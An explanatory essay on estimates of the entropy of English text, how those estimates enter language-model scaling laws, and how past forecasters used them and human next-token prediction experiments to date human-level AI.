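Even a perfect predictor would often guess the next word wrong. After "She ordered a cup of", a writer might continue with "tea" or "coffee", and the earlier text may not determine which. The best possible model gives every continuation its true probability, and its remaining loss is the entropy of the text, a minimum that more compute cannot lower.

A forecaster who knew the entropy of human text could calculate how much further a language model's loss could fall. But nobody can observe the true probabilities, because almost any passage of more than a few words occurs only once, so researchers have estimated the entropy indirectly, from people's guesses about what comes next in a text and from the shape of loss curves. Their estimates range from less than 0.5 to about 1.3 bits per character.

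### Entropy and divergence

Every model's loss is the sum of two parts:

loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the text

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the extra surprise from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is zero only when the two match exactly.

Suppose writers continue the sentence above with "tea" 90% of the time and "coffee" 10% of the time. A perfect model would have an average loss of 0.47 bits at that point. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.7 and "coffee" 0.3 would average 0.64 bits. Better training can remove only the difference of 0.17 bits, which is the model's divergence.

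Measuring a model's loss gives the sum and not the parts, so a measured loss is only an upper bound on the entropy. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that the two become equal only with unlimited data and a model able to make full use of it. To separate the parts, Henighan and colleagues fitted their loss curves with

L = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

where x is model size or compute. The second term shrinks towards zero as x grows, leaving L∞, the irreducible loss. They interpreted L∞ as the entropy of the data and the second term as the divergence.

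This interpretation assumes, as they state, that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data could reproduce the true probabilities exactly. If text has patterns that no transformer can learn, the constant includes the loss from those patterns and is higher than the entropy. The curve must also keep its shape far outside the measured range. Otherwise, the constant could be too high or too low.

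### Guessing letters and betting on them

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had people predict text. A subject read a passage up to some point and guessed the next character until the guess was right. The alphabet had 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. Given the 100 preceding characters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, the subject guessed 80 of 100 characters correctly on the first try and 7 on the second.

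Counts of guesses don't show how confident the subject was, so the same counts can come from texts with different entropies. If a subject needs one guess three-quarters of the time and two guesses otherwise, every character could be a choice between two candidates with odds of three to one, which gives 0.81 bits per character, or half the characters could be certain and the other half coin tosses, which gives 0.5 bits. Shannon derived formulas for these two extremes, which gave 1.3 and 0.6 bits per character when the subject knew the previous 100 characters.

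The upper bound holds no matter how well the subject guesses. The lower bound is much less certain, because Shannon proved it only for an ideal predictor. He argued from rough calculations that the lower-bound formula understates the entropy by more than people's imperfect guessing overstates it. He also acknowledged considerable sampling error. Using the same 100 guesses, Mahoney got bounds of 0.65 and 1.24 bits from the raw counts, and 0.68 and 1.43 bits after smoothing them.

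In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, the compression researcher Matt Mahoney narrowed the range by having a text-compression program play the Shannon game. He could calculate the program's actual loss from the size of the compressed file and see where it fell between the two bounds the game gave for the program. The result suggested that the entropy of English is below about 1.0 to 1.1 bits per character.

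Thomas Cover and Roger King (1978) replaced guesses with bets. Their subjects divided their capital among the 27 symbols, and the share on the correct symbol paid 27 to 1. Someone who bets in proportion to their beliefs reveals a probability for each symbol, so the game yields a single loss instead of a range:

bits per character = log₂ 27 − average of log₂(growth in capital per character)

For example, capital that grows elevenfold per character corresponds to an entropy of 1.3 bits per character. Twelve subjects bet on 75 characters from another passage of the Jefferson biography. Their average winnings gave an estimate of 1.34 bits per character, and combining their bets gave 1.25.

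Debowski (2018) states the theorem behind the method, which is that the result cannot be lower than the entropy rate over a long enough text. The gambling figure is therefore an upper bound, although it comes from a text of only 75 characters. Cover and King measured how well people predict one paragraph when they try hard, but not how much better a perfect predictor would do. The same is true of Gwern Branwen's figure of 0.7 bits per character for people, which forecasters used in 2020.

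### Constants from loss curves

Curve fitting can in principle give the entropy itself. It works best where models are already so good that the loss has nearly stopped falling. Henighan and colleagues found such cases outside language:

| Data | Irreducible loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.12–3.13 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.64 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.20–2.21 |
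| Video | 0.95–1.01 |
| Generated mathematics problems | 0.14–0.28 |

The two ends of each range come from fits against model size and against compute. An 8 × 8 image has 192 tokens, so its irreducible loss totals about 600 nats. Billion-parameter models came within a few nats of that. For mathematics, one fit gives twice the constant of the other, possibly because of a training setting that affects early and late progress differently. Henighan and colleagues gave no figure for language, because GPT-3's losses had not levelled off.

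In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues published a constant for language. Their formula for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that the constant in their loss formula, 1.69 nats per token, "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". This is close to Kaplan and colleagues' conjecture of 1.7. At the largest of the fixed compute budgets, 3 × 10²¹ operations, the terms for model size and data add up to about 0.55 nats, a quarter of the total loss, so the constant is well below any loss in those experiments.

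*Chinchilla Scaling* raised the formula's constant by 0.12 nats to 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The replicators recovered 240 of the training runs by reading the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, then refitted the formula. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The published exponents were also rounded too coarsely to fit the data well. The revision lowers the Chinchilla model's estimated reducible loss, the part that could still be removed, from about 0.23 nats to about 0.16, a drop of nearly a third.

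The standard error covers only noise in the data, not the choice of formula. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists several alternative formulas but notes substantial evidence for this one. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) is more critical. It fitted the Chinchilla formula to small runs and used it to predict larger ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew, and estimating the entropy requires extrapolating to infinite compute.

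The newest estimate is much lower. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured 77 public models and 98 versions of small models they had trained themselves. They used web pages collected in August 2026, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. Their fits give each family of models its own exponent but the same constant. The best value for the constant was 0.317 nats per byte, or 0.46 bits, with a range of 0.38 to 0.48 bits.

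### More context, less entropy

The entropy of the next character depends on how much of the text the predictor has read. A reader a hundred pages into a novel knows the names, the setting and the author's habits. Shannon thought his results levelled off at around 100 characters, but the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg later argued that they fit a curve that keeps falling in inverse proportion to the square root of the context length. If Hilberg was right, the entropy per character approaches zero as the context grows.

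Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested this with four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The loss per character on web pages showed no sign of levelling off at about 10,000 characters of context, though it fell more slowly than Hilberg's curve. Poetry was harder to predict, and its loss seemed to plateau. As the context grew, the models predicted an increasing share of tokens with near certainty. The researchers also counted pairs of characters, without using a model, and found weak statistical links between characters thousands of places apart.

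De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, extended these curves to unlimited context, using a theory based on randomly generated grammars. The resulting limits are about 0.7 to 0.84 bits per character for web pages and Wikipedia, and 1.2 for poetry. These limits overestimate the entropy because De Giuli extrapolated the context but not the models, so they still include errors that a larger model would avoid. For two of the models, the measured loss also kept falling at the longest contexts, while the theoretical curve flattened. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates converge so slowly that the long-run pattern remains an open question.

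### The estimates side by side

At 4.3 characters per token, one bit per character equals 2.98 nats per token. The table uses this rate regardless of which tokenizer the original study used.

| Source | Text | Kind of estimate | Bits per character | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | Biography | Lower bound, for an ideal predictor | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Shannon | Biography | Upper bound | 1.3 | 3.9 |
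| Cover and King | Biography | Upper bound | 1.25–1.34 | 3.7–4.0 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Web pages, books, news, code | Fitted constant | 0.57 | 1.69 |
| *Chinchilla Scaling* | Same as above | Refitted constant | 0.61 | 1.82 |
| De Giuli | Web pages and Wikipedia | Limit for unlimited context | 0.69–0.84 | 2.1–2.5 |
| De Giuli | Poetry | Limit for unlimited context | 1.20 | 3.6 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Web pages from 2026 | Fitted constant | 0.46 (0.38–0.48) | 1.36 (1.12–1.44) |

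GPT-3's fitted loss of 0.58 bits per character is below most of the values in the table. No model can have a loss lower than the entropy of the text it predicts, so these values cannot all be estimates of the same quantity.

The choice of text affects the estimates most. In tests by Hoffmann and colleagues, Chinchilla's loss ranged from 0.34 bits per byte on computer code to 1.11 on mathematics problems. Shannon found variation within ordinary English too, with newspapers, scientific writing and poetry harder to guess than the literary English he mostly used.

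Entropy estimates also use different alphabets. Shannon's subjects had to predict spaces but not capital letters, commas or digits. Spaces add almost no information once the words are known, so including them lowers the entropy per character, by 18 per cent over long passages according to Shannon's calculation, even though the content of the text is the same.

Tokenizers add uncertainty to the conversion. In Scheibner and colleagues' data, tokens average between 3.6 and 4.8 characters, depending on the model and the text. The Chinchilla constant of 1.69 nats per token could therefore equal anywhere from 0.51 to 0.68 bits per character, a range that includes Shannon's lower figure.

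The predictors also had different amounts of context: 100 characters for Shannon's subject, up to 1,024 tokens for the models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested on recent pages, and no limit in De Giuli's extrapolation. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used educational web pages and limited the context to 512 bytes, they estimated the floor at 0.59 bits per byte instead of 0.46. Some of that difference comes from the change of text.

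### Two curves that match until they separate

The 2020 laws were pure power laws, with no constant. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a forum post from 2022, puts the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas on the same axis. With c as the base-10 logarithm of training operations, they become

Kaplan: L = 26.387 / 10^(0.05c)

Chinchilla: L = 1.69 + 514.5 / 10^(0.156c) + 560.2 / 10^(0.1512c)

| Training operations | Pure power law | Power law plus constant |
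|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.96 | 3.00 |
| 10²¹ | 2.35 | 2.34 |
| 10²³ | 1.87 | 2.01 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.67 | 1.91 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.32 | 1.80 |
| 10³⁰ | 0.83 | 1.72 |

The two curves differ by less than 3 per cent between 10¹⁹ and 10²² operations. Part of this agreement is luck, since the formulas describe different text and tokenizers. But the agreement also shows that a constant is hard to detect from data in that range, a problem that Pearce and Song also found with small models.

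The curves give very different forecasts. Under the pure power law, a model would reach a loss of 1.4 nats per token at about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is less than the estimated compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Under the Chinchilla formula, no model would ever reach that loss.

The curve with a constant is more optimistic in one respect, though. Under the pure power law, halving the loss takes a million times more compute. Under the Chinchilla formula, halving the reducible loss, the part that models can still remove, takes about 90 times more. Progress therefore looks faster to a forecaster who tracks reducible loss instead of total loss. But calculating reducible loss requires a good value for the constant, which is the least certain number in the formula.

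The pure power law must fail at some point, but this is not enough to determine where the curve flattens. If the floor is 1.36 nats per token, as the 2026 estimate implies at 4.3 characters per token, models could improve much further than the Chinchilla constant implies.

### A forecast from 2021

A 2021 forecast for the prediction site Metaculus defined a human-level language model as one whose loss equals the entropy of English, a standard that the forecaster admitted was technically superhuman. The forecast used Shannon's lower figure for that entropy, 0.6 bits per character, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 10 per word at 5.6 characters per word. GPT-3 was already fairly close, with a perplexity of 20.5 per word on the Penn Treebank, a standard set of news articles.

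The forecaster collected record scores on language-modelling benchmarks, drew a straight line through each benchmark's records over time, and calculated when the line would reach 0.6. The median date was June 2022 and the mean was December 2024, although one benchmark gave 2034. Using other values between 0.4 and 0.8 moved the dates by a few years at most. The forecaster concluded that a human-level language model would probably arrive in the mid-2020s, with substantial uncertainty.

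Extrapolating with straight lines had an obvious weakness, which the forecaster partly acknowledged by calling the choice blind. A straight line has no lower bound, so it continues past the entropy at the same rate and eventually predicts a negative loss. A curve with a constant term slows as it approaches the entropy, so the last part of the decline takes much longer than the first.

Models reached the forecast loss at about the predicted time. In March 2022, Chinchilla scored 0.55 bits per byte on old books from Project Gutenberg and 0.56 on abstracts of medical papers, but 0.67 on web pages. Some of the books may have been in its training data. Chinchilla got 67.6 per cent on the MMLU exam questions, compared with an estimated 89.8 for human experts, so it was not the human-level model the forecaster had in mind.

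If the newest estimates are right, models had still not reached the entropy of human text by late 2026. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' comparison with 512 bytes of context, the best model was the openly available Kimi-K2-Base. Its loss was 0.638 bits per byte, about 8 per cent above the estimated floor of 0.593. Leading closed models might be closer, but their developers rarely publish comparable losses.

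The forecaster also expected language models to automate a good deal of paid work, and mentioned programming as OpenAI's main bet. Programmers were using the models widely by the mid-2020s, so that expectation was more accurate than the reasoning behind it. The models became useful before their divergence reached zero, and Shannon's 0.6 was neither the entropy of the text they predicted nor the loss at which they matched people.

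## Human-level text prediction as a forecasting target

Forecasters who couldn't determine the entropy of text could instead use human performance at predicting it as a target. If a model predicted the next word as well as a person does, perhaps it could also do whatever a person can do in writing. The threshold loss would then be a human reader's loss, and the scaling laws would give the compute needed to reach it. Gwern Branwen made a similar argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* and worked out dates in a footnote.

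In 2020 nobody had properly measured how well people predict web text. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) did so and found that people did worse than models far smaller than GPT-3.

### The pretraining argument

Branwen calls the argument the pretraining thesis, after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. People's writing depends on logic, cause and effect, history and knowledge of how objects behave, so a model has to take account of all of these to predict it perfectly. Simple statistics are enough for the easy predictions, but once a model has learned those statistics, more and more of its remaining errors are ones that only understanding can fix.

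The essay follows an imaginary model through training. Its figures are in bits per character, and Branwen says they are illustrative and based on watching small models that predict one character at a time.

| What the model has learned | Approximate loss (bits per character) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is | 5 |
| Which words exist, and how punctuation works | 3–4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | just under 3 |
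| Enough word order for sentences to start making sense | 2 |
| Enough to sound human for a few sentences | 1–2 |
| As much as a person | 0.7 |

A model that learns letter frequencies cuts its loss by three bits but still produces gibberish. The gap between a model that briefly sounds human and an actual person is only a little over 0.4 bits, but Branwen places nearly everything of interest in that gap, such as remembering which characters are dead, knowing that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt, and following the schemes of a dozen rivals at a dinner. Mistakes of this kind are so rare that fixing them barely lowers the average loss. Branwen writes that "the last bits are deepest" and compares them to the decisions in a human life, most of which everyone handles about equally well, though one bad choice among millions can put someone in prison.

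Branwen argued that a model with a loss below 0.7 could "replace humans in any kind of text-writing job". If so, human-level loss would be an excellent target for a forecast.

A perfect predictor would almost certainly have to understand whatever shaped the text. That doesn't imply that any model with a person's average loss also has a person's understanding, which is the claim a forecaster needs. Two predictors can reach the same average by being good at different things. For example, a model could make up for weak reasoning by knowing more names, stock phrases and spelling habits than any reader.

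Branwen also had doubts, writing that the thesis "never struck me as convincing". It seemed to Branwen like a magic trick, and AI research already had several methods that could solve everything in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. Learning to reason from text might take more text than exists. The models might be too small by an enormous factor, or have the wrong architecture for abstraction. Or a model might learn only surface patterns and facts, and never learn to reason.

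GPT-3 eased these doubts because its loss was still falling as expected and new abilities had appeared along the way. But Branwen could not tell which abilities would come next. Asking what a further fall in loss of about 30 per cent would bring, Branwen answered, "I don't know," and knew of nobody who did. A footnote from December 2020 adds that almost no researchers had said publicly what a model with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters could do.

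### An extrapolation to 2027 or 2038

Another footnote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* estimates when a model might match people, in a calculation that Branwen introduces as irresponsible. It assumes that GPT-3 makes about twice the error of a person. GPT-3's loss is 1.73 nats per token, so a person's would be about 0.86. Putting that into the GPT-3 compute law, with x as the multiple of GPT-3's 3,640 PF-days, gives

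2.57 × (3,640 × x)^−0.048 = 0.86

and x comes out at 2.2 million. The training run would need about 8 billion PF-days, or 7 × 10²⁹ operations.

Branwen turned this into a date in two ways:

- If the compute of the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, developers would need about 22 doublings, which takes 6.3 years and ends in 2027. (The exact figure is 21.1 doublings, which would end in mid-2026.)
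- GPT-3 cost about $5 million, so the larger run would have cost on the order of $10 trillion in 2020. Branwen used an estimate that the cost of a given level of performance halves every 16 months. After 14 halvings the price would be about $1 billion, in 2038.

The first date assumes that developers keep enlarging their training runs at the old pace regardless of cost, and the second assumes that they wait until the required run costs $1 billion. On the same cost trend, a developer willing to spend $10 billion could afford the run in about 2033, and one willing to spend $100 billion could afford it in about 2029. Branwen didn't expect the 3.4-month doubling to last, and cited predictions like this one as a good reason for doubt. The trend did break down, and even Grok 4's training run used only roughly 1/1,400 of the compute that the calculation requires.

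The calculation also applies the formula well beyond the range where anyone had reason to trust it. Eight billion PF-days is about 800,000 times the compute at the published intersection point. In the essay's main text, the curve continues for only about three more orders of magnitude before harder diminishing returns set in, but the footnote's calculation extends it by more than six.

### Bits, nats and perplexities

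Some of the essay's comparisons mix units. Branwen wrote that GPT-2 had a loss of about 3.3 and that GPT-3 had halved it to 1.73. The 3.3 is in bits per token, because it is the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, while the 1.73 is in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 had lowered it by a quarter.

This error made the link between loss and ability look weaker than it was. The leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 took a 25 per cent fall in loss, but Branwen thought it had taken 50 per cent, and wondered what another 30 per cent would do. By the same formula, a thousand times GPT-3's compute would lower the loss by another 28 per cent, to 1.24. The corrected numbers gave more reason to expect a second leap of similar size, but they still didn't show what it would consist of.

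The assumption that GPT-3 made twice a person's error has a similar problem. Branwen found no human results for WebText and had to estimate the ratio from other tests, which report perplexity. GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5 per word on one set of news text, while people were estimated at 12 on a different set. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 had a perplexity of 3.0, or 1.92 after seeing some examples. OpenAI had estimated human perplexity at 1 to 2 without giving a source. The LAMBADA passages were also ones that people had already completed correctly, which biases the comparison in people's favor.

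Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so halving the perplexity always subtracts 0.69 nats from the loss rather than halving it. The footnote mistakenly calls GPT-3's loss of 1.73 a perplexity. The table shows how the forecast changes under different readings of the human evidence, using Branwen's formula and trends throughout.

| Assumption about people | Human loss (nats per token) | Compute needed, relative to GPT-3 | Date if compute doubles every 3.4 months | Date when the run costs $1 billion |
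|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half GPT-3's loss | 0.86 | 2.2 million times | 2026 | 2038 |
| Half GPT-3's perplexity | 1.04 | 42,000 times | 2024 | 2030 |
| Same ratio of losses as perplexities of 12 and 20.5 imply | 1.43 | 58 times | 2022 | 2020 |
| 0.7 bits per character | 2.09 | one-fiftieth | Before GPT-3 | Before GPT-3 |

The last row uses the human level from Branwen's own pretraining argument, 0.7 bits per character. At 4.3 characters per token, that is 2.09 nats per token. GPT-3's loss was already well below that, so by this measure it had overtaken people. The essay's other figure for human performance is lower by a factor of 2.4, and reaching it would take millions of times GPT-3's compute.

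The figure of 0.86 nats is very unlikely to be right. It equals 0.29 bits per character, which is lower than all the estimates of the entropy of text, including the 2026 one. If those estimates are even roughly correct, no person or model could predict ordinary web pages that well.

### The argument over where human level was

In 2020 a forum user looked at the loss curves in the GPT-3 paper and asked where a human would fall on them. A version of Branwen's comparison circulating at the time rated GPT-2 as "near-human", which suggested that GPT-3 was already better than people at predicting text. The user said that if that was true, their AI timelines would get a bit longer.

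The user had worried that predicting internet text as well as a person required human-level general intelligence, in which case the scaling trend would produce such an intelligence within a few more versions of GPT. But if GPT-3 already predicted text better than people and was still bad at many things, then human-level text prediction evidently didn't require general intelligence, and GPT-6 or GPT-7 might still be very bad at something important.

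Branwen agreed that the pretraining thesis would be wrong if GPT-3 predicted text as well as people without having learned reasoning and world knowledge to a human level, since a model could then skip the important parts and make up the difference on the easy ones. But as far as Branwen could tell, GPT-3 was still substantially worse than people at predicting text.

Other users disagreed about that. One cited a presentation by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that listed word-level perplexities of 35.8 for GPT-2, 20.5 for GPT-3 and 12 for people. Branwen replied that the model and human figures came from different collections of text. Shlegeris and colleagues later made the same criticism, but they had a much more serious objection to how the human figure was obtained.

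The estimate of 12 for human perplexity comes from a 2017 study by Shen and colleagues, who based it on ratings of sentences and did not test how well people predict words. Raters scored sentences from 0 ("clearly inhuman") to 3 ("clearly human"), and the researchers divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s. They then fitted a curve relating this ratio to the perplexity of several language models, the best of which was a small network of an older type, and extended the curve far past that model to the ratio for human sentences. That ratio was eight to one, and the estimate of 12 depends on it. A forum commenter noticed that if raters had never given a human sentence a 0, the method would have assigned people a perplexity of 1, meaning that they could predict every word.

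Another user converted GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token to 0.62 bits per character, assuming four characters per token. This is below the range of 0.65 to 1.10 estimated for people in a paper on the entropy of printed text, so the user concluded that GPT-3 was probably already superhuman at this task. GPT-3 could have achieved this by modelling small regularities that contribute a lot to the entropy but that readers ignore because they carry little meaning. One example, from a related discussion, is whether a writer will type "that's" or "that is".

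A reader challenged the 0.7 figure after following the essay's reference and finding a list of estimates from 0.6 to more than 2 bits per character, with no 0.7 among them. Given that spread, the reader thought it very plausible that GPT-3 had beaten people. Branwen explained that 0.7 was a judgement, made by rounding down from a set of estimates that included Shannon's lower figure of 0.6, another of 0.8 and a range of higher ones. Branwen rounded down because such studies underestimate people. They use a narrow range of formal writing, give their subjects little training, and leave out riddles and complicated chains of cause and effect, where people ought to do well. Branwen would not have been shocked if the true figure were 0.6.

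That defence doesn't justify the comparison with GPT-3, because a person's loss on riddles, even if impressive, can't be compared with GPT-3's fitted loss of 1.73 nats per token, which is an average over web text. The most favourable guess about people, 0.6 bits per character, puts them roughly level with GPT-3. It comes to 1.79 nats per token, slightly worse than GPT-3's fitted loss, but it is slightly better than GPT-3's measured loss of 0.624 bits per byte on similar web pages. At 0.7 bits per character, people would be clearly behind on both measures.

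### Measuring people directly

Shlegeris and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety group Redwood Research, ran two experiments on OpenWebText, a public recreation of the web dataset OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

The first was a guessing game in which players worked through a random passage one token at a time, typing the token they thought most likely to come next and then seeing the right answer. Sixty people took part, some of them staff or advisers of the lab and the rest members of a Facebook group, at $30 an hour. They made 18,530 guesses. The researchers left out the 6.3 per cent of questions whose answers were line breaks or other invisible tokens, which players could not enter on the website.

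Players guessed correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-3. GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, over around five hours, and scored between 26 and 32 per cent. An earlier study by Goldstein and colleagues, using a podcast transcript, found a similar result. The combined guesses of 50 people were right 28 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-2.

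Accuracy is not loss, however, and a person can't write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. The second experiment got around this with comparisons. If one knows how likely a person thinks every token is relative to the true one, the probability of the true token follows:

probability of the true token = 1 ÷ (sum over all tokens of their likelihood relative to the true one)

Suppose there are only three candidate tokens, and a player considers one alternative half as likely as the true token and the other a quarter as likely. These relative likelihoods sum to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so the player gives the true token a probability of 1/1.75, or about 57 per cent.

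Comparing the real next token with every alternative in a 50,000-token vocabulary would take about 50,000 questions, so Shlegeris and colleagues drew the alternatives from GPT-2-small, a model with 117 million parameters, and weighted the answers to correct for how often it produces each token. Players saw up to 120 tokens of text and two candidates, the real next token and the one from GPT-2-small, and chose one of eleven probabilities from 1 to 99 per cent. The researchers designed the scoring so that players did best by honestly reporting the candidates' relative likelihood in the passage, rather than by guessing which one came from a model. Fifty-four people took part, and those who finished a full set of questions supplied 1,640 comparisons.

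People again did worse than GPT-2-small. This result is weaker than the one from the guessing game. It covers only 120 positions in the text, and it pools the answers as if all players had the same probabilities in mind. Some players found the scoring hard to understand, and it heavily penalises poor calibration. One player later reported keeping up with GPT-2-small most of the time, and losing the most points by failing to tell a 1 per cent chance from a 10 per cent one. The guessing game needs no probabilities, so bad calibration can't explain why people did worse there. With so few alternatives per passage, the method also tends to underestimate any predictor's loss, by as much as half a bit in the researchers' tests, which worked in people's favour.

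### Corrections before publication

The team first described the work in a forum post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*. In the first version of the paper, Shlegeris and colleagues concluded that people were worse than even a two-layer model they had built as a minimal example. Reviewers then asked for further checks, which changed the findings somewhat.

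Tokenization may explain much of the gap in accuracy between people and models. Players hadn't studied how GPT-2's tokenizer splits words, and the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were complete words (62 per cent of the total). But this filter also removes many rare names, which models predict better than people do, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to tokenization. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the gap, because GPT-Neo models were about equally accurate on text from their training data and on text held back from it.

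In the abstract of the version published in 2024, Shlegeris and colleagues compare people with the somewhat larger GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-2-large. In the discussion, they still rank people below GPT-2-small but acknowledge that some could beat small models with enough practice. Fabien Roger, who ran most of the analysis, wrote under the forum post that the original results had been "slightly overstated". Roger remained confident that people do much worse than the smallest models used in practice to generate text, which have about a billion parameters.

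The forum post also compares the results with Shannon's. His range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character corresponds to a perplexity of about 7 to 60 per token, and the new estimate for people was higher still. Shannon's subjects, his wife Mary and the engineer Bernard Oliver, may have been better at the game or more practised. GPT-3's fitted perplexity of 5.6 would be better than even the lowest value in Shannon's range.

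### Consequences for the forecast

If human-level text prediction had been the right threshold, the forecast date would have been about 2019, the year of GPT-2, but GPT-2 could not do a writer's job. Branwen had agreed that this outcome would refute the pretraining thesis, at least in the form a forecaster needs.

Shlegeris and colleagues explain the result by the difference between writing and predicting. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to assign the right probability to every plausible one and is also scored on features of the text that have nothing to do with making sense. General knowledge beyond what one person can remember also helps in predicting web text. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that the models' wider knowledge may confound the comparison, and adds that a model can beat people at predicting tokens and still be poor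 at planning. The confound matters most for a timeline, because if a model can outpredict people through knowledge of names and habits of phrasing, then its doing so is weak evidence about its reasoning.

Many readers of the forum post thought the contest was unfair because the token players had a few hours of practice at most, whereas the people AlphaGo beat had spent years on Go. One commenter argued that the brain constantly predicts incoming language, probably at least as well as a language model does, but that a person can't consult those predictions to play a strange computer game. The commenter suggested working out the brain's true loss indirectly, by finding the loss at which models match people on reading, writing and mathematics.

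The brain may well be better at predicting text than scores in the game suggest. But the proposed measurement can't help a forecaster, because it requires already knowing the loss at which models write and reason as well as people. That loss is the threshold the forecaster is trying to find, and anyone who knew it wouldn't need to know anything about human prediction.

### Prediction can be harder than writing

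An essay published after GPT-4 pointed out that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. A writer can multiply two large primes and publish the product followed by the primes, but a predictor has to factor the product to predict the primes that follow. The results section of a scientific paper reports findings that the researchers may not have been able to foresee. People also make mistakes, and a predictor has to anticipate which ones. A model trained on human text therefore isn't necessarily limited to human ability, and the essay concluded that GPT's task is harder than being a person.

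One reply accepted this claim about perfect prediction but doubted that it reveals much about real models. It gave the example of a rock-paper-scissors game in which each player sees the other's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the code, but a player can win a third of the time by choosing at random. GPT-4 was likewise far from perfect at predicting text. The reply predicted that AI would transform the world long before models came close to perfect prediction, partly by copying the steps of human reasoning that appear in their training text.

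Both sides of this exchange weaken the case for treating human-level loss as a landmark. A model can pass it while reasoning worse than people, and can keep gaining from better prediction long afterwards, so nothing in particular need happen when its loss equals a human's.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, proposed a different standard. A model would count as human-level when judges could no longer reliably tell a long passage of its writing from a human's, since such a model could directly replace human writers. The team replied that this measures the quality of generated text, whereas they had wanted to compare people and models on the task the models are trained on. Barnett's standard is closer to the real-world capability that timelines try to forecast, but dating it would require knowing how low a model's loss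 must be to meet it.

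## Converting the distance from entropy into a capability threshold

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu developed a theoretical method for calculating how low a model's loss must be before judges mistake its writing for a person's. Barnett's 2021 Metaculus forecast had placed human-level performance at the entropy of English. His forum post *A proposed method for forecasting AI* explains that, under the Chinchilla formula, a model's loss reaches the entropy only with infinite compute, so no date can be forecast for reaching that target. Human-level performance must come at a loss slightly above the entropy, and the new method had to calculate how far above.

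### How much text a judge needs

An ideal judge reads a text one token at a time to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. The judge knows how likely a person and the model each are to write any given token next. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds that a person wrote the text by the ratio of the person's probability to the model's.

Take the earlier example, in which people continue a sentence with "tea" 90 per cent of the time and otherwise with "coffee", while the model gives "tea" only 70 per cent. If the next word is "tea", the odds that a person wrote the text rise by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or 1.29. If it is "coffee", they fall to a third. Over many sentences written by people, the average change in the logarithm of the odds is

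0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.116 nats

This is the model's divergence, the same 0.17 bits as before, and it equals the reducible loss if the irreducible loss equals the entropy. For a judge who starts out undecided,

tokens needed ≈ ln(odds required) ÷ reducible loss per token

The Chinchilla formula, with its exponents rounded as published, gives the Chinchilla model a reducible loss of about 0.25 nats per token (0.23 with unrounded exponents). A judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 needs ln 100, or 4.6 nats, of evidence, which takes about 19 tokens, the length of a single sentence. Halving the reducible loss would double the number of tokens needed.

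*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) derives the relation from a statistical test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. The judge keeps reading until the odds pass a limit in either direction, and sometimes stops at the wrong limit. When those mistakes are included, a judge who wants 90 per cent confidence needs 1.76 nats on average, a little less than ln 9 (2.20 nats).

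How quickly the judge gathers evidence also depends on who wrote the text. A model's loss measures how quickly the judge recognises human text as human. The rate for recognising the model's own text depends on how often the model makes each choice. In the tea example, that rate is 0.154 nats per sentence, compared with 0.116 for human text. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) treats the two rates as equal once the model is close to human, which is reasonable for small differences.

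### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu's forecasting method, which Epoch AI named the Direct Approach, builds on this relation and assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence". If a model were worse than people at a task, a judge could use its mistakes to identify it, so a model that nobody can identify must be at least as good as the people it imitates. In their example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to distinguish a chess program from other grandmasters. Very few games last that long, so the program probably plays at about grandmaster level.

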